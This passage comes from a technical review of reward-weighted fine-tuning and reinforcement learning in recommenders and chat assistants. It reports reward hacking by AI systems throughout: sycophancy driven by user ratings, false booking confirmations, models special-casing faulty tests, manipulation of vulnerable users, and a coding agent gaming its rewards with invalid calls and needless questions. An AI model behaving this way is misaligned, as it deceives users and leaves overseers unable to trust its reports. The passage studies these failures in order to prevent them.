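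The table gives NDCG@10 for behaviour cloning and the percentage change from it for the other methods. The Netflix column has no behaviour cloning result, so its changes are relative to linear weighting.

| Method | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.130 | 0.175 | 0.033 | – |
| Linear weights | +10.2% | +5.4% | +6.4% | 0 |
| Exponential weights | +12.3% | +9.1% | +8.5% | +106.2% |
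| PPO | −76.8% | −33.6% | −71.3% | −4.9% |
| DPO | −93.0% | −88.8% | −97.6% | −99.3% |

Exponential weighting also scored highest on the other four ranking metrics in every dataset. But on the public data, most of its gain comes from using weights at all, and its lead over linear weighting is only 2–3.5%. On MovieLens 1M, it ranked the hidden item in the top ten in 16 more of the 1,530 cases than linear weighting did, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The larger datasets make the lead more believable. Unlike linear weighting, exponential weighting also had a temperature to tune, which worked best at about 0.5 to 1.

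On Netflix, exponential weighting scored more than twice as high as linear weighting, which is odd. The reward scale could be part of the reason, because linear weighting barely differs from imitation when every reward is far above zero. Without a behaviour cloning result, it is hard to tell whether exponential weighting did unusually well or linear weighting did unusually badly.

The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, SFT on only the logged items rated 4.5 or higher. This would match the training data to the test and be as simple as weighting.

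### Whether the reward model was hacked

Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the collapse of PPO and DPO to reward hacking and offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that the reward model was poor. They compared its errors with those of a simple predictor, the average rating other users had given the item.

| Dataset | Squared error, reward model | Squared error, item average | Absolute error, reward model | Absolute error, item average |
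|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 1.217 | 0.918 | 0.868 | 0.762 |
| MovieLens 20M | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| Amazon Books | 1.107 | 0.729 | 0.814 | 0.565 |
| Netflix | 2.486 | 2.568 | 1.916 | 2.442 |

The item average was clearly better on MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books, and the two predictors were about equal on MovieLens 20M. On Netflix's data, the reward model had the lower error on both measures, and its absolute error was 22% lower. The paper's text understates this result by describing the reward model as at best comparable to the item average. According to the text, the reward model also had the lowest squared error on Netflix, but the lowest value in the table, 2.412, is for a third predictor, the average of the user's own past ratings.

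The Netflix figures can't be right as labelled, because a mean absolute error is never larger than the square root of the mean squared error, and the square root of 2.486 is 1.58. They would make sense if the values labelled as mean squared errors were already square roots. That would not change which predictor did better.

PPO's results fit the reward hacking explanation fairly well. It lost over 70% on the two datasets where the reward model was much worse than the item average, and much less on the other two. DPO's results don't fit this pattern, since its largest loss was on Netflix's data. The reward model's errors were measured on items that users chose and rated. Errors on items the policy might generate instead matter more for hacking, but nobody has ratings for those items.

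The second kind of evidence is the average reward that the reward model predicts for each trained policy's recommendations. Chidambaram and colleagues computed this average by generating ten recommendations for each of 10,000 user histories. If a policy has hacked the reward model, the average should go up while recommendation quality goes down.

| Method | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books | Netflix |
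|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | −5.5% | +1.4% | +1.2% | 0 |
| Exponential weights | −4.5% | +3.3% | +1.3% | +17.3% |
| PPO | +15.8% | +0.4% | +4.0% | +13.4% |
| DPO | −12.8% | +17.7% | +13.5% | +19.2% |

As before, the changes are relative to behaviour cloning on the public data and to linear weighting on Netflix's.

Several results look like reward hacking. On MovieLens 1M, PPO raised the predicted reward by 15.8% but reduced NDCG@10 by 77%. DPO also raised the predicted reward while reducing NDCG@10 on the other three datasets. The paper reports that PPO and DPO had the highest predicted rewards on all four datasets, but this is true of both methods only on Amazon Books.

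On MovieLens 1M, DPO had the lowest predicted reward of any method, even though it was optimising for that reward, so something other than reward hacking must have gone wrong. One possible cause is DPO's tendency to move probability towards outputs that nobody has compared. On MovieLens 20M, PPO barely raised the predicted reward, finishing below both weighting methods, yet it lost a third of its NDCG@10. On Netflix's data, exponential weighting beat PPO on predicted reward without querying the reward model.

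PPO's shortfall against linear weighting on Netflix's data is also too small to call a collapse at the top of the list. If linear weighting beat behaviour cloning by at least 5% there, as it did on the public datasets, PPO roughly matched behaviour cloning on NDCG@10. PPO did worse further down the list, and the share of hidden items in its top 50 was 36% lower than with linear weighting.

The baselines may have been weak. Neither the description of the experiments nor the appendix mentions a KL penalty for PPO, a value of β for DPO, or any tuning of either method. In the summarisation experiment in the previous section, PPO did far worse without the KL penalty, so PPO without it is a poor guide to what RLHF can do in a recommender. The appendix also reports that both methods collapsed fairly early in training, as one would expect if nothing kept them close to the starting model.

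### What the ranking metric favours

Even a perfect reward model could have led to low scores in these tests. Suppose a user would give 5 stars to 100 films in the catalogue, and a recommender suggests ten of them at random. The hidden film is only one of the 100, so the list contains it 10% of the time, and the average NDCG@10 is about 0.045. Behaviour cloning scored higher on MovieLens 1M, where it found the hidden film 24% of the time and had an NDCG@10 of 0.130.

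The metric favours policies that stay close to the logs because it measures whether a model can predict what the user chose. Reward-weighted SFT trains the model for nearly the same task, since it raises the probability of items that people chose, especially those they rated highly, and the test items are selected in a similar way.

The reward model in these experiments predicts ratings only for items that the user has already selected, so maximising its predictions ignores whether anyone would select the item. A film that someone would rate 5 stars is of little use if they would never play it. Weighted SFT learns from the log which items users tend to select, because popular items appear there often. Part of PPO's trouble may therefore come from a reward that leaves out selection, and predicting ratings more accurately wouldn't fix that.

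Chidambaram and colleagues didn't run a live test, which could separate these explanations by showing people the recommendations and recording what they do. They limit their claims to settings like theirs, where each user has tried a small part of a large catalogue. They expect PPO and DPO to do better when a reward model generalises well or when comparisons cover most of the catalogue.

An earlier Netflix experiment suggests that a noisy reward model can still be useful for weighting. In an October 2025 blog post, Chidambaram, Xu and colleagues describe advantage-weighted SFT, which fine-tunes on logged choices weighted by advantages derived from a reward model. In tests on user histories with above-median total reward, it ranked items better than reward-weighted behaviour cloning, PPO, DPO and conservative Q-learning, an offline method that gives low values to actions the data don't support.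 The reward model predicted individual ratings little better than simple averages did, but it distinguished high-reward events from low-reward ones often enough to help.

### Live tests at Netflix

Netflix has tested on its users two systems that weight logged examples. GenPage, the homepage generator from the first section, is the closer of the two to training on observed rewards. Wang and colleagues pretrained it on successful pages, then used what they call weighted binary classification. The sign of each title's observed reward becomes a yes-or-no label, and the size of the reward becomes a weight. The reward for a row combines the rewards of the titles in it.

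If z is the model's score for a title and σ is the logistic function, the loss for that title is

−|r| log σ(z) if r > 0, and −|r| log(1 − σ(z)) if r < 0

Unlike reward-weighted SFT, this method scores each title separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of probability among all titles. It can also learn from bad outcomes without the instability of negative weights. For a disliked title, the gradient with respect to z is proportional to σ(z), which fades to zero as the model becomes confident that the title is bad.

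Netflix also adds random titles as negative examples. A rarely shown title appears as a random negative much more often than as a success, so the model gives it a low value unless there is good evidence for a higher one. Wang and colleagues describe this as mild pessimism. It keeps the model from promoting obscure titles because of a few chance successes, although it also favours titles that are already popular.

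In a 14-day A/B test, the best of five GenPage variants raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%). Wang and colleagues call this one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. All five variants improved on the production system, and GenPage also responded 20% faster. However, the mix of recommended titles shifted unintentionally, for example between films and series and between new and older titles. Wang and colleagues suspect that parts of the old system, including the reward formula, do not yet suit the new model.

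The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rewards, because GenPage also replaced a chain of specialised models with one transformer, and no group saw pages from an unweighted version. Offline experiments suggest that other changes mattered a lot. Giving the model more information about the user cut its loss by about 6.9% in total, whereas making the model 7.5 times larger cut it by only 1.3%.

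Netflix has also trained a version of GenPage with reinforcement learning, but had not deployed it when Wang and colleagues published their results in June 2026. This version uses a variant of GRPO, a reward model for whole pages, and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the pretrained model. A reward for the whole page can account for how titles and rows affect one another. For example, a row of half-watched series near the top may stop people from browsing further.

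In offline tests, the reinforcement learning version raised the predicted page reward and produced more varied pages, even though its objective did not include variety. But the policy had been trained against the same reward model that scored these pages, so Wang and colleagues call the evaluation "largely circular". They plan to test this version on users after improving the reward model and the evaluation.

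The second system, Netflix's *GenRec* (August 2026), uses a language model to rank titles from a written summary of each user's history. Reward models set its training weights. Some estimate whether an activity leads people to return or explore more of the catalogue, and others balance films against games, live events and podcasts.

Netflix gave GenRec about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. The core metric rose by 0.006% compared with the existing ranker, a difference that is statistically significant only because Netflix has so many users. GenRec used about 40 times fewer labelled examples in its final training stage. As with GenPage, the test compared two whole systems and didn't include an unweighted version of GenRec. The gains from GenPage and GenRec aren't comparable because the tests covered different parts of the service and used different baselines.

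The further gains from GRPO in the team's preliminary experiments show that reinforcement learning does not always collapse in a recommender.

### Live tests at JD

A different system from JD.com, also called *GenRec* (April 2026), does use reinforcement learning in production. It describes each product with a short sequence of codes, called a semantic ID, and recommends a product by generating its codes. The first training stage is unweighted SFT on everything a user interacted with on a page, with purchases first, then clicks, then items the user only saw.

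The second stage uses a method called GRPO-SR, which adds several safeguards to GRPO. A learned reward model scores each generated product between 0 and 1, and a relevance check sets the score to zero if the product is not relevant enough to the user. A product that the user clicked or bought gets the highest score in its group. The loss also includes an ordinary SFT term on clicked and bought products, which keeps the policy close to users' real behaviour.

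The table shows how much the safeguards matter. The hit rate is the share of test cases where the user's next item was among the model's top 50. An invalid ID is a sequence of codes that matches no product.

| Training | Hit rate, top 50 | Predicted reward, one recommendation | Invalid IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.9% | 0.103 | 5.0% |
| GRPO without the relevance check | 69.8% | 0.105 | 1.8% |
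| GRPO with the check | 72.5% | 0.118 | 6.0% |
| GRPO-SR without the check | 70.2% | 0.107 | 2.0% |
| GRPO-SR with the check | 74.4% | 0.121 | 2.7% |

Without the relevance check, the predicted reward rose slightly and the hit rate fell below that of SFT. The JD team interprets this as reward hacking. The policy learned to generate valid codes, because only real products can earn a reward, but the products were less relevant. The drop in hit rate was far smaller than in the PPO and DPO experiments above, and adding the check raised the hit rate above that of SFT.

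JD then ran the SFT and GRPO-SR models for a month, each on 10% of its homepage traffic. Compared with the existing system, SFT raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. GRPO-SR raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%, and JD has since deployed it fully. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture and SFT, with reinforcement learning adding about one percentage point to each measure. Both models' gains over the existing system were statistically significant, but the paper doesn't report a test of the difference between the two models. It also doesn't test a reward-weighted version of SFT, which would have been the most useful comparison.

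Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more critical of reward models in a later JD paper, *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. They used JD's production ranker as the reward model and measured the hit rate, which is how often the trained system put the user's next item in its top ten. Plain GRPO raised the predicted click reward from 0.198 to 0.216, but the hit rate fell from 11.0% to 10.4% and the share of invalid IDs rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. This is a clearer case of reward hacking than most in the Chidambaram experiments. A fixed mixture of GRPO and SFT had the highest predicted click reward, 0.239, and a hit rate of 11.1%, almost the same as before training.

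AdaGRPO applies reinforcement learning only to examples that pass two checks. First, the user's real next item must fall outside the top third of the policy's candidates, so that there is something to improve. Second, the reward model must rank that item in its top third and rank five products generated for other users near the bottom. Every other example gets ordinary SFT. AdaGRPO's hit rate peaked at 12.2% and was 11.6% at the end of training.

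Xu and colleagues support the first check with an analysis of 50 candidates per user. Reordering the candidates by the reward model's scores moved the real next item up by only half a place on average. When the policy had ranked that item outside its top third, the reordering moved it up by 11.4 places, from about 30th to 19th. Some of this improvement is a selection effect, because items chosen for being low in one ranking tend to rise in any other. A random order would have moved them to about 25th, so the reward model did better than chance by six or seven places.

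Another table in the paper raises doubts about the size of AdaGRPO's advantage. It splits the test users into five equal groups by difficulty. AdaGRPO's lead over the fixed mixture is 0.05 percentage points when the groups are averaged but 0.57 points in the overall results, and these figures can't both be right if they cover the same test users.

The live results are more encouraging. In a test lasting about a week, AdaGRPO raised item page views by 0.43%, click-through rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. The fixed mixture had no significant effect on these measures in an earlier test. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly, because the tests ran at different times with different control groups. AdaGRPO also increased the number of product categories that users clicked on, so it doesn't seem to have narrowed the recommendations.

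Still, the JD experiments suggest that scale could be a problem. Xu and colleagues used only 175,000 user histories from one week. When they trained on more data with standard GRPO, the hit rate dropped sharply as the policy exploited the reward model, and they had not found a reliable fix.

### Reinforcement learning without a reward model

Reinforcement learning can also fail in recommenders when there is no reward model to hack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, trained a system at Meta to recommend posts from Facebook Groups. Their GRPO reward was whether the generated post matched the one the user engaged with next. After 1,000 GRPO steps, the system's top-ten hit rate was 6.51%, compared with 6.67% for the SFT model it started from.

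The reason was that in about 95% of groups, every sample was wrong and got the same reward, so GRPO had no training signal. A second reward, which gave more credit for ranking the correct post higher, made no difference because there was usually no correct post to rank. The policy hardly moved from its starting point. SFT doesn't have this problem, because it trains on the correct post whether or not the model would have generated it.

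Even when the model does find some correct items, training can improve the top of its list while making results further down worse. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained recommenders with GRPO on five Amazon datasets, again with a reward for matching the logged item. On office products, NDCG@10 rose from 11.6% to 12.6%, but the share of test cases with the user's next item in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. Losses deep in the list were smaller on the other four datasets. These losses matter because many recommenders pass hundreds of candidates to another model, which makes the final choice.

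Chen and colleagues first rule out the objective as the cause. If p(i|x) is the probability that a user with history x chooses item i next, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(i|x) exp(p(i|x)/β), where π₀ is the SFT model. This is the same exponential formula as before, with the probability of being chosen as the reward. The optimal policy can move one item above another only if users are more likely to choose it, so its lists, whatever their length, are on average never worse than the SFT model's.

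The problem comes from estimating this policy with one logged choice per user. GRPO samples 16 plausible items, rewards the one the user chose, and penalizes the other 15. Many of those are good recommendations that the user happened not to pick, and some are what similar users want. Since all users share one network, penalizing an item for one user also lowers its rank for others. Suppose black printer ink is a plausible suggestion for thousands of office customers but is seldom any one customer's next purchase. GRPO would penalize it for most of them, and it would drop down the list even for customers who need it.

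To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained models with only some of the updates. Removing the penalties eliminated both the losses deep in the list and the gain at the top. Training with only the penalties lowered the share of next items ranked in the top 500 by about 20 percentage points. At the same depth, DPO lost 4.1 points on office products when its rejected items came from the SFT model's suggestions, and none when they were chosen at random.

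These results support training with positive weights when a recommender has to supply a long list of candidates, because this training never treats an unchosen item as wrong. It produces a smaller gain at the top of the list, where penalties on close competitors help. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this trade-off by adding a term to GRPO that preserves the SFT model's ordering of unsampled items. On office products, this recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost in the top 500 and kept the improvement in the top ten.

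Their survey of industrial systems includes a case where a reward model worked well when used after training. OneRec, a video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou, generates 512 candidates per request. In a live test, showing users the generator's own top choices changed time spent in the app by 0.01% compared with the existing system. Using a reward model to choose among the candidates raised it by 0.54%. This selection improved on the generator's own ranking, even though picking the best of 512 outputs can favour ones that the reward model overrates.

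## Reward hacking that remains when feedback is observed directly

Chidambaram and colleagues call exponential reward weighting "immune to reward hacking". In their analysis of noisy feedback, they assume that each observed reward equals the true reward plus an independent error that averages zero. Accidental clicks may fit this assumption, but if most readers overrate answers that praise them, the errors won't average zero, however many ratings are collected.

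When rewards are error-free, the weighted policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the logging policy. For the chat company, this means earning star ratings that are at least as high. Ratings can rise because the assistant gives better answers or because it gets better at pleasing people, and the proof covers both cases. The second case is an example of feedback gaming, which means learning to please or mislead the people or checks that give the feedback.

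The company's assistant could learn reward hacking in three ways. Users may like bad answers, the log may contain answers that earned high ratings through deception, and the company may keep retraining the assistant on its own newly rated answers.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Users of Meta's assistant can react to a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. It then trained several versions of the assistant, giving predicted hearts more or less weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't tried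 to leave.

The problem began with the hearts, although training also used a reward model and searched new responses for high predicted scores. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give one as they end a conversation. If Meta had skipped the reward model and fine-tuned only on messages with hearts, "bye" would have been twice as common in the training data as in the log. Some of those goodbyes were appropriate, so a model that recognised the end of a conversation wouldn't need to say goodbye anywhere else. Mild weights would have had almost no effect, because hearts are so rare. With a reward of 1 for a heart and 0 otherwise, exponential weighting at λ = 1 would raise the share of "bye" messages by only about 0.2% of its original value.

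Users also seldom give hearts to refusals, even correct ones. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on its separate safety reward to correct for this. If the chat company trains only on user ratings, it has no such correction.

Thumbs-up ratings can favour sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company doesn't mention a reward model for the thumbs data, but it almost certainly used one, because its reinforcement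 learning scores newly generated responses that no user has rated.

OpenAI's live tests didn't catch the new model's sycophancy. Users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The tests measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and a test that counts the same kind of feedback used in training is a poor way to find out whether that feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

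*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at ratings directly, so its finding doesn't depend on a reward model or on any training. It examined real conversations for signs that the assistant might disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or replacing their judgement with its own. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. These conversations may also differ in topic, so the comparison doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering parts, but weighting training by those ratings would still favour these conversations.

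Ratings do contain useful information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Meta found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using its assistant. So we need to know when weighting by an imperfect rating makes a bad behaviour more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact answer for exponential weights. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that show the behaviour. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over those responses, and m₀ the average over the rest. In the ideal policy, the share changes by

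p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

The behaviour therefore spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. The paper is about RLHF, but this result is for a fixed reward, so it applies equally to observed ratings.

Average ratings don't always determine whether training makes agreement with users more or less common. Suppose users state a false belief, and half of the logged answers correct it and get 4 stars. The other half agree with the user. Half of these are persuasive and get 5 stars, and the rest are clumsy and get 2. Corrections have the higher average, 4 against 3.5, so linear weights reduce the share of answers that agree from 50% to 47%. Exponential weights with temperature λ = 3 reduce it to 49%, but at λ = 1 the 5-star answers dominate and it rises to 59%. Lowering the temperature can therefore make training increase sycophancy even when corrections are rated higher on average.

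The factor p(1 − p) is small when the logging policy almost always behaves the same way. If only 1% of the logged answers had agreed with the user, with the same mix of ratings, λ = 1 would raise agreement only to 1.4%.

### High ratings earned by deception

Some false answers get high ratings because the user doesn't know they are false. Suppose a user asks the assistant to book a flight and the booking tool returns an error. An honest assistant reports the error and gets 1 star. A dishonest one says that the flight is booked and gets 5 stars, because the user rates the answer before finding out. At λ = 1, reward weighting gives the lie about 55 times the weight of the honest answer.

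The company can't tell from the ratings alone which of its 5-star answers were lies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a general form of this argument for reinforcement learning in which a verifier, such as a program, marks outputs as right or wrong. Even if a monitor can see every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's probabilities and gradients, it can't identify which approved responses are correct, because the same records are compatible with different sets of correct responses. The monitor needs a source of information about correctness other than the verifier.

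The chat company's servers probably recorded the booking error, so the company could find the false confirmations and remove them or give them a low reward. It could also ask experts to check a sample of highly rated answers, particularly on topics where users can't easily judge accuracy.

Automatic checks can also be incomplete. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible for them. Training on an exact check of the explanations raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 in two runs. Another check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and training on it taught the model to pad its list. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a monitor that measured only length would have missed the problem.

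These experiments used online reinforcement learning, but a model can learn the same behavior from a fixed log. If the log includes padded explanations that passed the weaker check, reward weighting treats them as successes.

### How far one round can go

The formula for the ideal policy limits how much a single round of training can amplify a behaviour. Compared with the logging policy, π* multiplies each output's probability by exp(r(x, y)/λ)/Z(x). The numerator is at most exp(r_max/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Z(x) is an average of exp(r/λ), so it can't be less than exp(r_min/λ), where r_min is the lowest. Therefore

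π*(y|x) ≤ πβ(y|x) · exp((r_max − r_min)/λ)

The same limit applies to a behaviour as a whole, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that show it. On a five-star scale, the reward range is 4, so at λ = 1 no output or behaviour can become more than about 55 times as likely. A behaviour that appears in one of every 10,000 responses can rise to at most about 0.55% of responses.

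If the company deploys the new model, collects fresh ratings and trains again, the same limit applies starting from 0.55%, so the limit after two rounds is about 30%. The table compares this limit with two exact calculations for a behaviour that always gets 5 stars. In the first, which is the worst case, every other response gets 1 star. In the second, the other responses have the frequencies and ratings of the four-response example.

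| Rounds at λ = 1 | Upper bound | All other responses get 1 star | Others as in the four-response example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.54% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 0.13% |
| 3 | No limit | 94% | 0.17% |

In the four-response example, the behaviour never exceeds 0.2% of responses, however many rounds the company runs, because response D, which is honest, also gets 5 stars and was 500 times more common at the start. Feedback gaming becomes dangerous when it earns higher ratings than any honest response. The failed booking is an example, because the truth is disappointing however well the assistant puts it.

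Even a single round can be unsafe if the temperature is low. One round at λ = 0.5 has the same effect as two at λ = 1, so it could raise the behaviour from 0.01% to 23%. Linear weights on a scale from 1 to 5 can multiply a behaviour's share by at most 5, and filtering can multiply it by at most 1 divided by the fraction of responses kept. If the company keeps only 5-star responses and the only 5-star answer to some prompt is a lie, one round can make that lie the standard answer.

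The same kind of bound applies to the ideal RLHF policy, but the bound is less useful because a reward model's scores have no fixed range.

### Why a real network can exceed the bound

The bound applies to a policy that matches π* exactly for every prompt. In a real network, what the model learns from one prompt can affect its answers to another, so the network can exceed the bound. For example, if users give 5 stars to extravagant praise for their poems, the assistant may start to praise business plans in the same way, even if the log contains no such praise for business plans and the bound for those prompts is therefore zero.

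The initial model may also flatter people more than the models that produced the logged responses did, and a few passes over the log may not undo this. Training without the normaliser gives more weight to highly rated prompts, which can make the problem worse if flattery raises ratings on many of them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran an experiment close to a single round of filtered SFT. They had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass on the versions that the majority preferred, without training a reward model. GPT-4o later checked new messages for harmful behaviour.

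| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |

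Nine of the ten rates went up. In the ideal case, keeping the better of two messages can at most double a behaviour's share, but Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose by a factor of 2.4. With 1,024 test articles, that is an increase from about 17 posts to 41, while doubling would give 34. The difference of about seven posts could easily be due to chance.

Most of the other increases are small too. The main comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that one offline round can make a model more deceptive. Selection increases deception only when the audience prefers the deceptive version, which is consistent with the fall in Llama's social media disinformation.

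Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a clearer violation of the bound. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. The model could solve the problem correctly and fail that test, or cheat by writing code that treated the test's input as a special case. The experiment had three steps:

1. Generate solutions with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to cheat. The model cheated 28% of the time.
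2. Remove every solution that cheats, using a language model as a judge and then manual checks. This left 146 honest solutions.
3. Fine-tune the model on these solutions with the system prompt removed.

The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training used no reward model, and the data gave no weight to cheating, so the ideal policy would never have cheated.

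The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. SFT trained the model on this reasoning as well as on the solutions, so it taught the model to think about passing the tests even though every solution was honest. When Azarbal and colleagues left the system prompt in place during training, cheating fell. When they removed the prompt, cheating still fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, but by less than with the prompt in place.

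The chat company could make this mistake by accident. If last year's system prompts included an instruction to keep users happy above all else, and the company now trains on the assistant's responses without those prompts, the new model may learn to behave that way by default. The company should store the full system prompt with every record and include it in training.

A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, uses this effect to reduce gaming. Its method generates responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. This kept models from learning several kinds of gaming, including sycophancy and special-casing incorrect tests. The chat company can't choose the prompts that produced its existing log, but it could use this method when it collects new responses.

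### Retraining on the model's own outputs

Each time a company deploys a model, logs its responses and trains on the new ratings, the model can find more behaviour that users reward. This search is slower than RLHF's but has the same basic steps. If the ratings stay the same and the network matches the ideal policy after each round, four quarterly rounds at λ = 1 are equivalent to one round at λ = 0.25. Amplification is then limited to a factor of almost nine million.

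Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a loop of this kind in four settings. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users simulated by other language models, which also rated its messages. Without training a reward model, the researchers labelled the best and worst conversations as positive and negative examples, trained Llama on them with KTO, and started again with the new model.

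| Setting | What the user does | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Describes a temptation, such as drug use | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

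The starting model had safety training and rarely behaved badly in most of these settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The only exploration came from random variation in its own responses, some of which users rewarded. Several Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave badly.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users give sensible feedback. When only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and give it only to them. Reward weighting could have the same effect, because the ideal policy is computed separately for each context. If the context shows which kind of user is asking, sensible ratings from the other 98% don't reduce the weight on harmful answers to the 2%, which would be 200,000 records in the chat company's log.

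These results come from repeated training on fresh conversations, so they don't show what a single offline pass would do. The training also used the KTO loss instead of reward-weighted SFT, although preliminary experiments with a form of expert iteration gave similar results. Expert iteration usually means sampling outputs, keeping the best and fine-tuning on them, which is close to repeated filtered SFT.

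The main weakness is the simulated users, which Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour in certain situations. They acknowledge that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users would respond in the same way.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding standard safety data to each round. This had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. In the therapy setting, it made the model look less harmful on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity without making it behave much better. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests, even without the safety data.

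Before training, they also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful. This often helped but didn't solve the problem. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. For the chat company, this means that a filter designed for the harmful behaviour seen last year may miss what the next model learns to do.

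*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the coding tool Cursor improved its autocomplete model by training on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. The company later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can collect user feedback, retrain and release a new version as often as every five hours. The post doesn't mention a learned reward model. In live tests, code edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

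Composer also found two ways to game its rewards. The system originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

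Reward-weighted SFT with positive weights would avoid the first trick but not the second. A discarded example has zero weight, less than any failure kept in the data, so broken calls would become less common. But a clarifying question with a neutral reward would get more weight than an edit with a negative reward, so the model would learn to ask more questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because people trying to get work done will notice when the model fails to help them. This is true of broken tool calls and needless questions, which annoy people. As users see more of a behaviour they dislike, its ratings fall, and the next round of training reduces it. But this process can't correct behaviour that users like, such as flattery, or that they don't detect before rating it, such as a false booking confirmation.

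Stopping after one round has a drawback, because the most useful data often come from the latest model. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which covers 15 versions of Meta's social chat models, Meta compared reinforcement learning on recent user prompts with the same training on prompts from older versions' traffic. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users. Meta did use reward models, and in one version emoji use spiked and engagement dropped. Meta then changed the data and the annotator instructions, and emoji use fell in later versions.

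Meta also checks whether features such as emoji, length and stock phrases are more common in high-scoring responses than in low-scoring ones. The chat company could run the same comparison on its log before choosing the weights, then repeat it on each new model's responses. This would probably reveal a habit like saying goodbye too often. The company would still need the server records to find false booking confirmations, because they are worded just like true ones.

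## What noisy feedback does to the weights

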